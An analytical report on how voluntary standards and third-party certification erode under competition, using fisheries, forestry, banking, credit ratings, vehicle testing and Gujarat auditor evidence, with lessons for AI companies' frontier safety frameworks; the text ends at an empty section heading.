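# How Voluntary Standards Erode Under Competitive Pressure, and What This Means for AI Safety Commitments

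## Voluntary standards and what it means for one to erode

A voluntary standard is a set of requirements that organisations may adopt but that no law obliges them to meet. Fisheries adopt such standards to put a sustainability label on their fish, forestry companies to sell certified timber, and manufacturers to show that they manage their pollution. Legal scholars count these standards as "soft law", meaning norms without binding force. According to Coglianese in *Environmental Soft Law as a Governance Strategy*, the usual reasons for relying on them are that private bodies can set them up while a legislature is deadlocked and can adapt them more easily than a statute. But in the three schemes he examined, which covered environmental management, forests and green buildings, participation was modest and the environmental effects seemed rather small.

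Because adoption is optional, an organisation that finds a standard too burdensome can drop it or move to an easier one. This gives the people who maintain the standard a reason to keep its requirements bearable, and sometimes they do so by weakening them. Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety policies that they can also loosen when the policies become burdensome.

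### The parties and who pays them

The standard owner writes and revises the criteria. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, allows the owner to be a government authority, a trade association or even a group of certifiers. The certifier audits organisations to check whether they meet the criteria, and an accreditor checks the certifier. The adopters are the fisheries, mills or factories that seek the certificate. Buyers and the public see the label but almost never the audit behind it. Some scholars call the combination of standard-setting, certification and accreditation a "tripartite standards regime". *Tripartite standards regime* adds that a formal standard also needs relatively clear sanctions for violations.

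The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes participants, who operate under a scheme's rules but don't help make them, from members, who help to develop, revise or approve them. This distinction matters for erosion because when a scheme's adopters are also members, the organisations that stricter criteria would burden have a say in setting them.

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) is a non-profit that owns a label for wild-caught seafood. According to MSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a fishery pays its auditor directly and MSC receives nothing from either of them. MSC is funded by donations and by royalties from the brands and restaurants that display its label. A separate body, Assurance Services International (ASI), accredits the auditors. MSC presents this separation as a safeguard against conflicts of interest, and it does remove the most obvious one, because MSC collects no fee for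 passing a fishery. But royalties depend on the supply of certified fish. MSC had an income of £32.73 million in the year to March 2023, and according to its *Our funding and finances*, it aims to hold nine to twelve months of reserves, partly against "the loss or withdrawal of certified products". MSC therefore has a financial interest in keeping fisheries in the scheme.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which owns a standard for forest management, gets money from its adopters more directly, by charging an annual fee through the certifiers. In *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2025), FSC announced a 5.7% inflation adjustment for 2026 and asked certifiers to adjust their prices and inform certificate holders. Bureau Veritas, a large certifier, includes in its *FSC® certification documents and standards* a form that clients fill in before the audit so that it can calculate FSC's fees.

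Certifiers also pay fees. FSC does not issue certificates itself and sends prospective certifiers to ASI, which has its own fee schedule. ASI began in 2005 as FSC's accreditation body (FSC, 2026), and the two are still close. According to ASI in North America's *Governance*, FSC owns ASI's North American sister company, although a committee of outside experts makes the accreditation decisions independently. The roles are therefore separated only to a degree, even in schemes that take separation seriously.

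ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, calls the client's payment "a potential threat to impartiality". It also warns of self-review, where a body checks its own work, and of auditors who grow too familiar with a client or feel coerced. The rulebook still lets clients pay their certifiers, but a certifier has to document each threat, show how it removes or reduces it, and refuse the job if the relationship is unacceptable, as when a wholly owned subsidiary asks its parent company for a certificate.

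### Four ways a standard can weaken

The stringency of a standard is how demanding it is. It depends on the issues the standard covers, how binding its wording is and the performance level it requires. Suppose a label for textile dye works allows at most 5 milligrams of a certain solvent per litre of waste water. There are four ways to make that rule less demanding, and they differ mainly in how easily an outsider can notice each one.

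The owner can lower the criterion itself by raising the limit to 10 milligrams or removing the solvent from the list. Anyone who compares the old and new editions will see the change. ISEAL, a membership association for sustainability standards, calls such a change "substantive" in its *Code of Good Practice for Sustainability Systems* (2023) because it alters the practices or performance that the adopter must deliver. Owners can make non-substantive changes, such as clearer language, through a much less formal process. For example, ISEAL says that version 1.1 of the code itself, in force since September 2025, contains only editorial and non-substantive changes.

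That lighter procedure lets a standard's owner weaken it by making the wording vaguer. If the limit becomes "as low as practicable", two auditors can take the same sample and reach opposite results without either being wrong. Changing a single verb may be enough. In ISO/IEC's drafting convention, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so replacing "shall" with "should" turns an obligation into advice. ISEAL tries to prevent this kind of weakening by asking that every requirement be auditable, verifiable or measurable.

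Exemptions reduce the number of organisations a limit applies to without changing the limit itself. For example, the limit might stay at 5 milligrams but no longer apply to works built before 2000, or in drought years, when there is less water to dilute the solvent. Each exemption may be sensible, but together they can leave the rule binding on hardly anyone, and a reader who checks only the headline number will miss this. ISEAL expects owners to follow a set procedure for exceptions, let stakeholders comment on proposed ones, and publish any variances.

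Lenient checking can weaken a standard without changing its text, so a study that looks only at the wording of standards will tend to undercount weakening. An auditor might announce a visit a month ahead, take one sample from the cleanest outlet, or accept a promise as proof of repair. ISEAL's remedies are exercises that help auditors interpret the rules the same way, certification decisions made by someone other than the auditor, and oversight that is independent of the certifiers. Even under those rules, outsiders get only a partial view, because violations corrected before the certification decision can stay unpublished.

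### Erosion and justified revision

A voluntary standard erodes when its text or enforcement becomes less strict because of pressure to keep adopters, and not because of better knowledge of the risk. Some loosening is therefore not erosion. ISEAL gives the case of a standard that restricts certain pesticides and so drives farmers to more dangerous ones that the standard's owner has not yet prohibited. If the owner lifted the restriction for that reason, the standard would be less strict but would not have eroded, and the fields would quite possibly be safer. A standard also does not erode merely because it stays the same while better practice spreads, though it may become useless.

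The definition is hard to apply because it depends on why a standard changed, and outsiders can rarely see the cause. Even the members of a standards committee may disagree about why they voted as they did. But outsiders can observe the conduct around the change, and three tests rely on that conduct.

One test is whether the owner published its reasons and evidence. ISEAL requires at least one round of public consultation on a revision. The owner must then publish the comments, or accurate summaries of them, and explain how it considered each material issue. An owner that allows urgent changes without consultation must publicly justify the urgency and consult on the change at the next review. ISEAL permits urgent changes only to address unintended harm done by the standard. Its two examples are the pesticide case and a safety rule that turns out to discriminate against women workers, and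 neither involves losing members.

Timing also matters. Relaxing a limit that every adopter already meets saves nobody much money. The same change looks more like erosion if the standard's owner makes it a few weeks before an audit round that many adopters were going to fail, because it comes just before the limit would have cost them money.

The remaining test is whether anything equivalent replaced what the owner removed. Under ISEAL's approach, an owner that wants to recognise another organisation's standard as equal to its own has to compare the sustainability performance of the two, either as the requirements intend it or as audits find it. The same comparison works between old and new editions of one standard.

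These tests can give conflicting results. In the dye works example, suppose the standard's owner had already written in a stricter limit that would lower the permitted solvent from 5 milligrams per litre to 2 from January. In November the owner cancels the change, which would have cost 60 of the 200 labelled works their label. The owner publishes a laboratory study, with all the data, showing that the usual test cannot reliably tell 2 milligrams from 4. In place of the lower limit, the owner requires every works to store the solvent in sealed tanks by the following summer.

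Judged by the published evidence, this is an exemplary revision. Judged by timing, it looks like erosion, since the owner acted two months before it would have lost nearly a third of its adopters. The replacement can't be judged until audits under the new rule show whether sealed tanks keep more solvent out of the river than the lower limit would have. The change may be both revision and erosion, since the flaw in the laboratory test is real, but somebody found it because 60 works had a strong reason to look. It would help to know whether the owner knew about the measurement problem when it adopted the limit, who paid for the study, and whether the limit of 2 milligrams will return once a better test exists.

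The three tests should carry different weights. An owner can easily write reasons after making the decision, so the absence of published reasons is more informative than their presence. Bad timing is innocent more often than critics allow, because flaws in a rule tend to surface when people start preparing to comply with it. The replacement test is the most informative because it concerns the protection itself, but it takes the longest to apply and requires someone to measure results.

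### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. An early example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company also describes the safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests. A framework may also contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready. The company itself writes the policy and can amend it, tests its own models, and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice.

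In certification terms, the company is the standard's owner, certifier and adopter, and the framework need not provide for an accreditor. The closest older standard is probably ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. It calls on companies to analyze their own risks and write their own policies, "in effect, to regulate themselves", as Coglianese puts it. But an ISO committee maintains the text, which no single company can rewrite, and a company that wants to convince outsiders it complies can hire a certifier.

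Outside evaluators restore the missing separation only if the company does not control their work. ISO/IEC define a third-party check as one by a body that is independent of the organisation providing the thing under assessment and has no interest in it as a user. Independence means freedom from that organisation's control or authority. A consultant who acts on a company's behalf and under its control is still performing a first-party check, just as the company would be if it examined itself.

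An AI company can weaken its framework in all four ways. It can raise a threshold, replace "will" with "aims to", exempt models that it uses only internally, or test a model less thoroughly than before. But the pressure to do so is different. MSC has to worry that fisheries will leave, while an AI company with its own framework is the only adopter. The pressure on the company comes from having to keep its own commitments, which can delay a release or require months of extra security work while a competitor goes ahead. A fishery unhappy with MSC's criteria must persuade others to change them or give up the label, whereas an AI company can amend its policy and continue to say that it follows it.

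## Why competition can lower a standard, and when it raises one

A fishery that gives up the MSC label loses the extra income the label brought, unless it can get the same fish certified under a rival label on easier terms. In some economic models, the arrival of such a rival lowers a strict standard, but in others the standard stays the same or even rises.

### An illustration with two labels

In this example with invented numbers, a firm spends 10 to qualify for a strict label and can then charge 12 more for its goods, so it gains 2. A lax label costs the firm only 4. Buyers can't reliably tell the two labels apart. They have known the strict one longer and pay somewhat more for it, but the lax one still earns a premium of 8. A firm therefore gains 4 from the lax label, and firms switch to it. To match that gain, the owner of the strict label must cut the cost of compliance from 10 to 8.

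If the owner manages this with quicker audits and less paperwork, the standard has not eroded. But these changes can save only so much, and the obvious way to save the rest is to drop requirements. Buyers then keep paying the premium of 12 only as long as they don't notice that the standard is weaker.

Now suppose that buyers learn to tell the labels apart and the premium on the lax one falls to 5. A firm then gains only 1 from the lax label, compared with 2 from the strict one, so firms keep the strict label. They would do so at any lax premium below 6, so buyers can still place some value on the lax label.

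The example takes buyers' beliefs as given. In practice buyers form those beliefs partly by watching what certifiers approve, and firms know this when they choose a certifier.

### Choosing a certifier

Forum shopping means choosing the standard or certifier most likely to approve. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), this does not necessarily lead to ever weaker certification. The paper considers a sponsor, such as a company with a new technology, that wants users to adopt its product. Users can't fully judge the product, so the sponsor seeks an endorsement.

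Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form. A user's benefit from the product is

*U* = *a* + *b* + *c*

where *a* is the product's known appeal, *b* is a hidden part of its quality, and *c* is whatever the sponsor concedes to users, such as a free licence to its patents. Concessions reduce the sponsor's profit, π. The sponsor first picks a certifier and a level of concessions. The certifier then discovers *b* and endorses the product if *U* + απ is at least zero. The weight α measures how much the certifier cares about the sponsor's profit. A certifier with α at zero endorses only products that benefit users, while one with a high α will also pass some that leave users slightly worse off.

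Users know α, so they estimate a product's quality given that this particular certifier approved it, and adopt the product only if the estimate is high enough. A tougher certifier approves less often, but its approval is more persuasive. The sponsor therefore does best with the friendliest certifier whose approval still persuades users. A sponsor with a less appealing product needs a tougher certifier and must also make more concessions.

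Forum shopping need not make certification worthless, because a certifier that approved everything would give users no information and so would have no customers. Lerner and Tirole also find that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's own choice when the product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation of attractive products makes society worse off. These results all depend on users knowing exactly how friendly each certifier is to sponsors, which someone buying fish is unlikely to know.

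Chiao and colleagues tested the model on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and computing. As the model predicts, the bodies friendlier to sponsors demanded weaker concessions from them. This relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Where there are only a few, the theory allows the opposite pattern, in which a body that cares about users may ask for little to attract the sponsors with the strongest technologies. That is quite close to erosion, but it results from a shortage of standards bodies. The sample contains only bodies that still existed when the researchers collected their data, so it can't show whether others failed because they were too strict or too lenient.

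### Paying for a good rating

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) drops the assumption that everyone sees through the certifier. Its certifiers are credit rating agencies, which tell investors how likely an investment is to default. In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest sometimes do. An agency posts its fee, studies the investment, receives a signal that is right more often than not, and proposes a rating. The issuer, the company selling the investment, pays only if it chooses to publish the rating.

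Some investors understand this arrangement and discount the ratings accordingly. Others take the ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their own pay hardly depends on how the investment turns out.

No issuer will pay for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only from good ones. But if it gives an investment a good rating against its own evidence and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore its later ratings. The agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the chance of a default multiplied by the future profit it would lose. Inflation is more tempting when a larger share of investors are trusting, because a good rating is then worth more to the issuer.

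A second agency makes lying less profitable, because each agency can charge only for what its good rating adds to the other's. But each agency probably also has less future business to protect, so it is unclear whether competition makes the agencies more honest. The main result of Bolton and colleagues does not depend on this, because they compare one honest agency with two honest agencies and find that two are worse.

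This happens because the issuer gets two chances at a good rating and can hide a bad one. Suppose each agency judges correctly 80% of the time. A single agency will then call a bad investment good in 20% of cases, but at least one of two agencies will do so in 36%. Trusting investors see only the good rating and don't know that the other agency disagreed, so they lose the extra information a second rating should provide.

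An exception to this result is that two honest agencies do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings, although this combination can arise only if few investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues also tried a version with two periods, in which an agency caught lying in the first loses its profits in the second. The exception disappears in that version, because a single agency is honest under the same condition as two competing agencies. Two periods are few for studying reputation, though, and Bolton and colleagues say that a longer horizon could yield interesting results.

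### Two labels that buyers understand

Better information can help confused or trusting buyers, but it does not fully prevent the harm from competing labels. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), Fischer and Lyon assume that labels never err and that buyers know exactly what each one requires, and they still find that a second label can leave the environment worse off.

In their model, firms face different costs of reducing environmental harm. A firm with unit cost θ pays θ*s* to meet a standard *s*, and the label earns it a price *p*(*s*), which rises with the standard at a decreasing rate. The firm adopts the label if *p*(*s*) − θ*s* is more than it would earn without one, so a stricter label always attracts fewer firms. One label belongs to an environmental NGO, which wants the greatest total improvement, and the other to an industry association, which wants the greatest total profit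 for its firms.

An NGO with the market to itself sets a stricter standard than an industry association would in the same position, under fairly mild assumptions about how costs vary between firms. When both offer labels and the association's is the weaker, the association sets its standard lower than it would have alone, because the NGO's label attracts the firms with the lowest costs. Those firms would have wanted a demanding industry standard, and the association is left with firms that find improvement expensive.

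Fischer and Lyon work this out for costs spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 and a price of ln(1 + *s*). Multiplying each standard by the share of firms that adopt it gives the total improvement.

| Labels available | NGO standard | Firms with NGO label | Industry standard | Firms with industry label | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGO only | 9.00 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Industry only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
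| Both | 9.00 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 |

The NGO keeps its standard at 9 and loses nearly half of its adopters. Some firms do much less than before, while others that had no label now do a little. These two effects cancel exactly, but only because costs are evenly spread.

In simulations with other cost distributions, the association loosened its standard every time. The NGO sometimes loosened its own and sometimes tightened it, giving up wide adoption to get greater improvements from its most committed firms. Whenever the NGO loosened its standard, environmental outcomes were worse than under the NGO label alone. In one simulation, where buyers already paid a good premium for modest improvements, the NGO lowered its standard and its share of firms still fell from 80% to 20%.

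Harm was most likely when firms had similar costs, because both labels then competed for the same firms. It was least likely when only a few specialists could improve cheaply, because a second label could then bring in firms that the strict one excluded. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that rival labels may be useful while an industry is still learning, and should perhaps merge later.

In this model, adding an NGO label to a market that has only an industry label always helps, but adding an industry label to a market that has only an NGO label can do damage. Forestry followed the second order. The American Forest and Paper Association launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative a year after the FSC was created.

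A standard's owner might avoid choosing between strictness and reach by adding tiers, such as silver below gold. In the model in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019), an owner without rivals still prefers a single pass mark when, among other conditions, enough producers can achieve quality cheaply.

### A reputation that firms share

Buyers often can't tell an industry's firms or their labels apart, so one firm's scandal hurts all of them. Suppose there are ten firms, and each can save 3 by being careless. One firm's carelessness costs the industry 10 in lost sales, or 1 per firm, so a firm that cuts corners gains 2 whatever the others do. But if all ten cut corners, each saves 3 and loses 10. This free-rider problem is worse when nobody checks the standard, because a careless firm can display the pledge too.

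Firms might also police one another. With the same numbers, a single careless firm costs the other nine a total of 9, so they would be willing to spend up to that amount to stop it. They could insist on audits, or expel members that fail them. But policing has a free-rider problem too, since each firm would rather leave the expense and unpleasantness to the others. Policing is probably easiest in an industry with a few large firms, each of which bears much of the damage itself. Firms also have reason to police only what outsiders are likely to discover, and hiding a failure protects their shared reputation about as well as preventing it.

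Many banks that finance dams, mines and power plants belong to the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of such projects. *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) quotes a campaigner who considered many of the signatories free riders. The banks wanted every competitor to sign, particularly in China and India, because borrowers could otherwise go to a lender with looser terms. Some AI companies have since responded to a similar worry by adding competitor clauses to their safety frameworks, which make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

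However, recruiting every bank requires a standard that is easy to join. According to the campaigners, a bank only had to issue a press release to become an Equator bank.

### Rivalry for credibility and promises that come to bind

There are good reasons to think competition pushes standards up. A label is worth money only while people believe it. If it has a rival, critics can compare the two sets of criteria and embarrass the owner of the weaker one, who then has to tighten it or lose some of the premium. Lerner and Tirole's model supports part of this argument, since a sponsor whose product people doubt has to seek out a tough certifier. Firms' interests can also change, because a firm that has paid for cleaner equipment gains from a stricter rule that its laggard competitors can't meet. On this view, an easy standard may be a good way to begin, because it attracts firms and the owner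 can raise the requirements later.

Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, apply this kind of reasoning to forest certification. They argue that one should judge a strategic decision partly by whether it could later trigger a "race to the top", and that public policy matters more to this than earlier scholars had thought. They explain how standards might ratchet up but leave open how often this happens.

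The Equator Principles are a good test of whether promises made for show can later bind those who made them, because the banks that launched them had an obvious motive for show. Campaigners had attacked four large banks over the projects they financed. In June 2003 those four and six others launched the principles, which had 70 adopters by September 2011.

Haack and colleagues interviewed 34 people, eight of them twice, and analysed more than 750 documents from 2003 to 2010. They heard that some banks got around the rules by inventing risk categories such as "B+" to keep projects out of the strictest class, and that others relabelled project loans as ordinary corporate finance, which the principles did not cover.

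But the banks began to talk differently. At first they wrote mainly about how many banks had joined and why joining made business sense, while campaigners complained that little had happened inside the banks. Between 2007 and 2010 the banks' documents increasingly discussed implementation, transparency and enforcement, as the campaigners had been doing. Haack and colleagues suggest that this could lead to real change. When critics point out the gap between promise and practice, the bank promises to close it, which gives the critics something more specific to check. The specialists the bank has hired to apply the principles also want the work to matter, and some of them cooperate with the campaigners. One campaigner said the banks would usually resist a demand at a meeting and come back some years later with a watered-down version of it.

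The evidence for this theory is only suggestive. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the criticism caused the banks to change their language. They also measured mostly language. One campaign group in their documents objected that nobody knew whether a bank's decisions to finance 20 projects and turn down 66 had improved anything on the ground.

In its response to the draft of the third version of the principles, BankTrack, a network of campaign groups that monitors the banks, accused them of still financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling. BankTrack would probably have asked for more in any case, but its complaint concerns what the banks were funding. It suggests that years of public promises had not constrained the banks very much, at least on fossil fuels.

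### The conditions on which the theories disagree

The optimistic theories hold only if buyers, or somebody acting for them, can see how strict a standard is. Fischer and Lyon describe an earlier two-firm model by Ben Youssef and Abderrazak in which a second label always improves environmental protection if buyers are fully informed, but reduces it if they can't tell which label is stricter. Fischer and Lyon's own results are less reassuring, because informed buyers may still be happy to pay for a modest label. Informing buyers stops a lax label from benefiting from a strict one's reputation, but firms may still prefer an honest label that is cheaper to meet.

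A second condition is how easily adopters can leave. In the illustration above, a switching cost of more than 2 would have kept every firm with the strict label even while buyers were confused. Campaigners were already watching the Equator banks and would have noticed a formal exit. But a bank could keep a single loan outside the principles by calling it something else, and few people would know. Public promises can bind an organisation only if this kind of partial exit is also difficult.

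Who pays the certifier, and when, also matters. In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies inflate ratings because they earn nothing from a bad one, a conflict of interest that researchers have also studied in experiments with auditors. In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers for the initial analysis in advance. In the model, payment in advance removes the reason to inflate, but issuers can still shop around and hide the ratings they dislike. Forcing agencies to disclose every rating removes that problem as well. But an agency paid in advance has less reason to do careful work, so somebody would still have to check its methods.

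The last condition is whether failures become visible. A default is public, and Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can then tell whether the agency lied, though they call this assumption "somewhat extreme". An overcut forest in a remote valley may never be noticed. Failures can also be too rare to deter anyone. Few investments default in a boom, so an agency is unlikely to lose its reputation over an inflated rating just when there is most business to win.

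Unsuccessful applications are even harder to see, and models lead to different conclusions about the remedy. Bolton and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, find that certifiers keep rejections secret partly because applicants fear the stigma. In their model, forcing certifiers to reveal rejections benefits sellers but leaves buyers knowing less about the quality of what they buy.

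## Experiments and statistical studies of auditors and rival labels

The models' results depend heavily on how auditors behave when the organisations they check also choose and pay them. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed this arrangement for some factories but not others.

### Auditors that factories could not choose

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and the boiler smoke, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, a firm may audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues,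 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues enrolled 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

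- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

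The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at a sample of these plants without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust from boilers, including 73% that were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be compliant.

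Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they did not depend on the owner, so the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. Auditors under the new system were still not entirely honest, since 39% of the dust readings they reported were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

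About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treated group, a modest difference relative to the normal spread of readings, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit was 57% at the untreated plants and less than three percentage points higher at the treated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

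The reason seems to be that only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over by a factor of ten. Honest audits changed a plant's conduct when a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. A few very dirty plants in the untreated group also account for part of the measured effect. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, but Duflo and colleagues argue against doing so because those plants had long records of violations.

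The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. But the bonus began for every treated plant at the same time, so something else that changed then may have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also think that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and report no more accurately, and even an auditor who is checked has a reason to stay lenient if he still needs to be rehired. Two years may also be too short to show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who check them.

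Voluntary standards face a further difficulty because companies can leave them. A timber company that disliked its assigned auditor could give up the label, whereas the law required the plants in Gujarat to undergo an audit.

### More garages nearby, more cars that pass

The Gujarat experiment took away the factory's choice of auditor, but it didn't vary how many auditors were competing. Vehicle testing in New York State gives better evidence on the effect of competition. Private garages test the emissions of most cars, and the state fixes the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by testing leniently and then earn money repairing their cars.

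In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 facilities. The facilities had an average of 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher in the raw data, and 0.09 points higher after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood.

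Each extra rival raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that roughly one in a hundred cars that would otherwise fail gets through the test. The first rival probably has about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had about six rivals. Garages had good reason to worry about losing customers, because an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

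Perhaps places with many garages simply have better cars, or mechanics there learn tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues had several ways of checking this:

- Some facilities test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a utility, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, which leaves some of its self-checks incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so the older ones were easier to pass dishonestly. An extra rival went with an increase of 0.25 points for the older cars and practically none for the newer ones.
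- Garages in their first year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. Most new garages close within two years, so they have an urgent need for customers.
- Owners of luxury cars are less likely than other owners to switch garages when there are rivals nearby, and rivals made no clear difference to the pass rates of luxury cars.

It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all four patterns. But the garages weren't randomly assigned to their locations, and Bennett and colleagues say they can't definitively call the relationship causal. They also inferred leniency from pass rates and didn't measure the cars' actual emissions.

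They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. They also suggest that these wrong passes added as much pollution as a million extra cars. That second figure is much less reliable, because it assumes that every wrongly passed car pollutes about 20 times as much as the average. That is true of the worst 1% of cars, but about 7% of cars fail.

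The fixed price may have made the problem worse by leaving garages fewer honest ways to compete. But free pricing does not solve it, since the auditors in Gujarat undercut one another on price and also falsified their readings.

### A third credit rating agency

Hardly anyone outside a garage studies its record, so a garage has little reputation for strictness to lose. Credit rating agencies should have more to lose, because a rating is valuable to the company that pays for it only if investors believe it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew by merger and acquisition. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

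Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in one large part of the transport sector. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies behaved when they had more competition.

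Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded on the bonds. The ratings also predicted default less accurately. Agencies divide companies into "investment grade", which are supposed to be fairly safe, and "speculative grade". In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, a speculative-grade company was 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as an investment-grade one when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

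In Bolton and colleagues' model, competition does harm partly because a company can ask two agencies for a rating and hide the worse one. Hiding ratings can't explain much here, since Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every publicly issued corporate bond in the United States whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition gave each agency less reason to protect its reputation, because it had less future business to lose.

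Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to get worse anyway. Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt. Company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries had probably not become harder to judge.

But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined this question, controlling for industry differences that the data do not record directly, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. This casts serious doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings. It bears less directly on the finding about defaults, but that finding also depends on Fitch's uneven growth, so I don't consider it settled.

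Competition also seems to work better in some related markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market, and other research that found competition made stock analysts more accurate. Stock analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts can soon be checked, whereas a corporate bond may not mature for 20 years.

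### Rival certifiers under a single label

Forest certification is voluntary, so it is closer to the standards this report examines. A company that wants the FSC label can choose among competing certifiers. They all award the same label, and buyers of paper or timber do not see which one did the audit, so a strict certifier earns no extra trust from them.

Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, compared these certifiers using FSC's published audit reports. The reports list the violations the certifier found, which the company must correct to keep the label. Her data cover forests in the Americas and large parts of Asia that held a certificate at some point between 2015 and 2019, and include more than 6,000 yearly observations. Isman also surveyed forest managers in 24 languages about what they paid and obtained more than 380 price quotes.

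After allowing for differences between forests and between audits, she estimates that the most lenient certifier reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. Certifiers reported about twice as many violations when the accreditation body inspected them, which suggests that many auditors can find more violations than they normally report.

Forest companies appear to value leniency highly. Isman estimates that the average company would pay over $4,000 more, about 40% of the average fee, for a certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations than a competitor. Companies don't all move to the most lenient certifier, largely because switching is troublesome. A company would pay a similar amount to stay with its current certifier.

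Isman used her model to simulate what would happen if FSC required more rigorous audits. Companies that stayed would have to correct more violations, but some would leave and correct none. The gains outweighed the losses until the minimum level of rigour had risen by about 250%. In another simulation, FSC excluded the most lenient certifier, and participation fell by almost 6%, but overall quality, counting the forests that left, rose by 2.5%.

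If these results are right, FSC could demand much more of its certifiers before the loss of members made the effort pointless. The estimate of the exact turning point is unreliable, though, because the strictest certifier reports only about three times as many violations as the most lenient, and a 250% increase in the minimum is probably outside the range of the data.

Isman also could not observe the true number of violations, so she inferred rigour from the number reported. If badly run forests tend to choose particular certifiers, that could distort the comparison, and her correction for this rests on statistical assumptions. "Quality" in her simulations means the number of violations that auditors report and companies then correct, which does not directly measure the condition of the forest.

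More importantly, the model takes each certifier's rigour as given rather than as a response to its rivals. So the results show that customers reward leniency, but they can't show that competition made any certifier more lenient.

### A pledge without outside auditors

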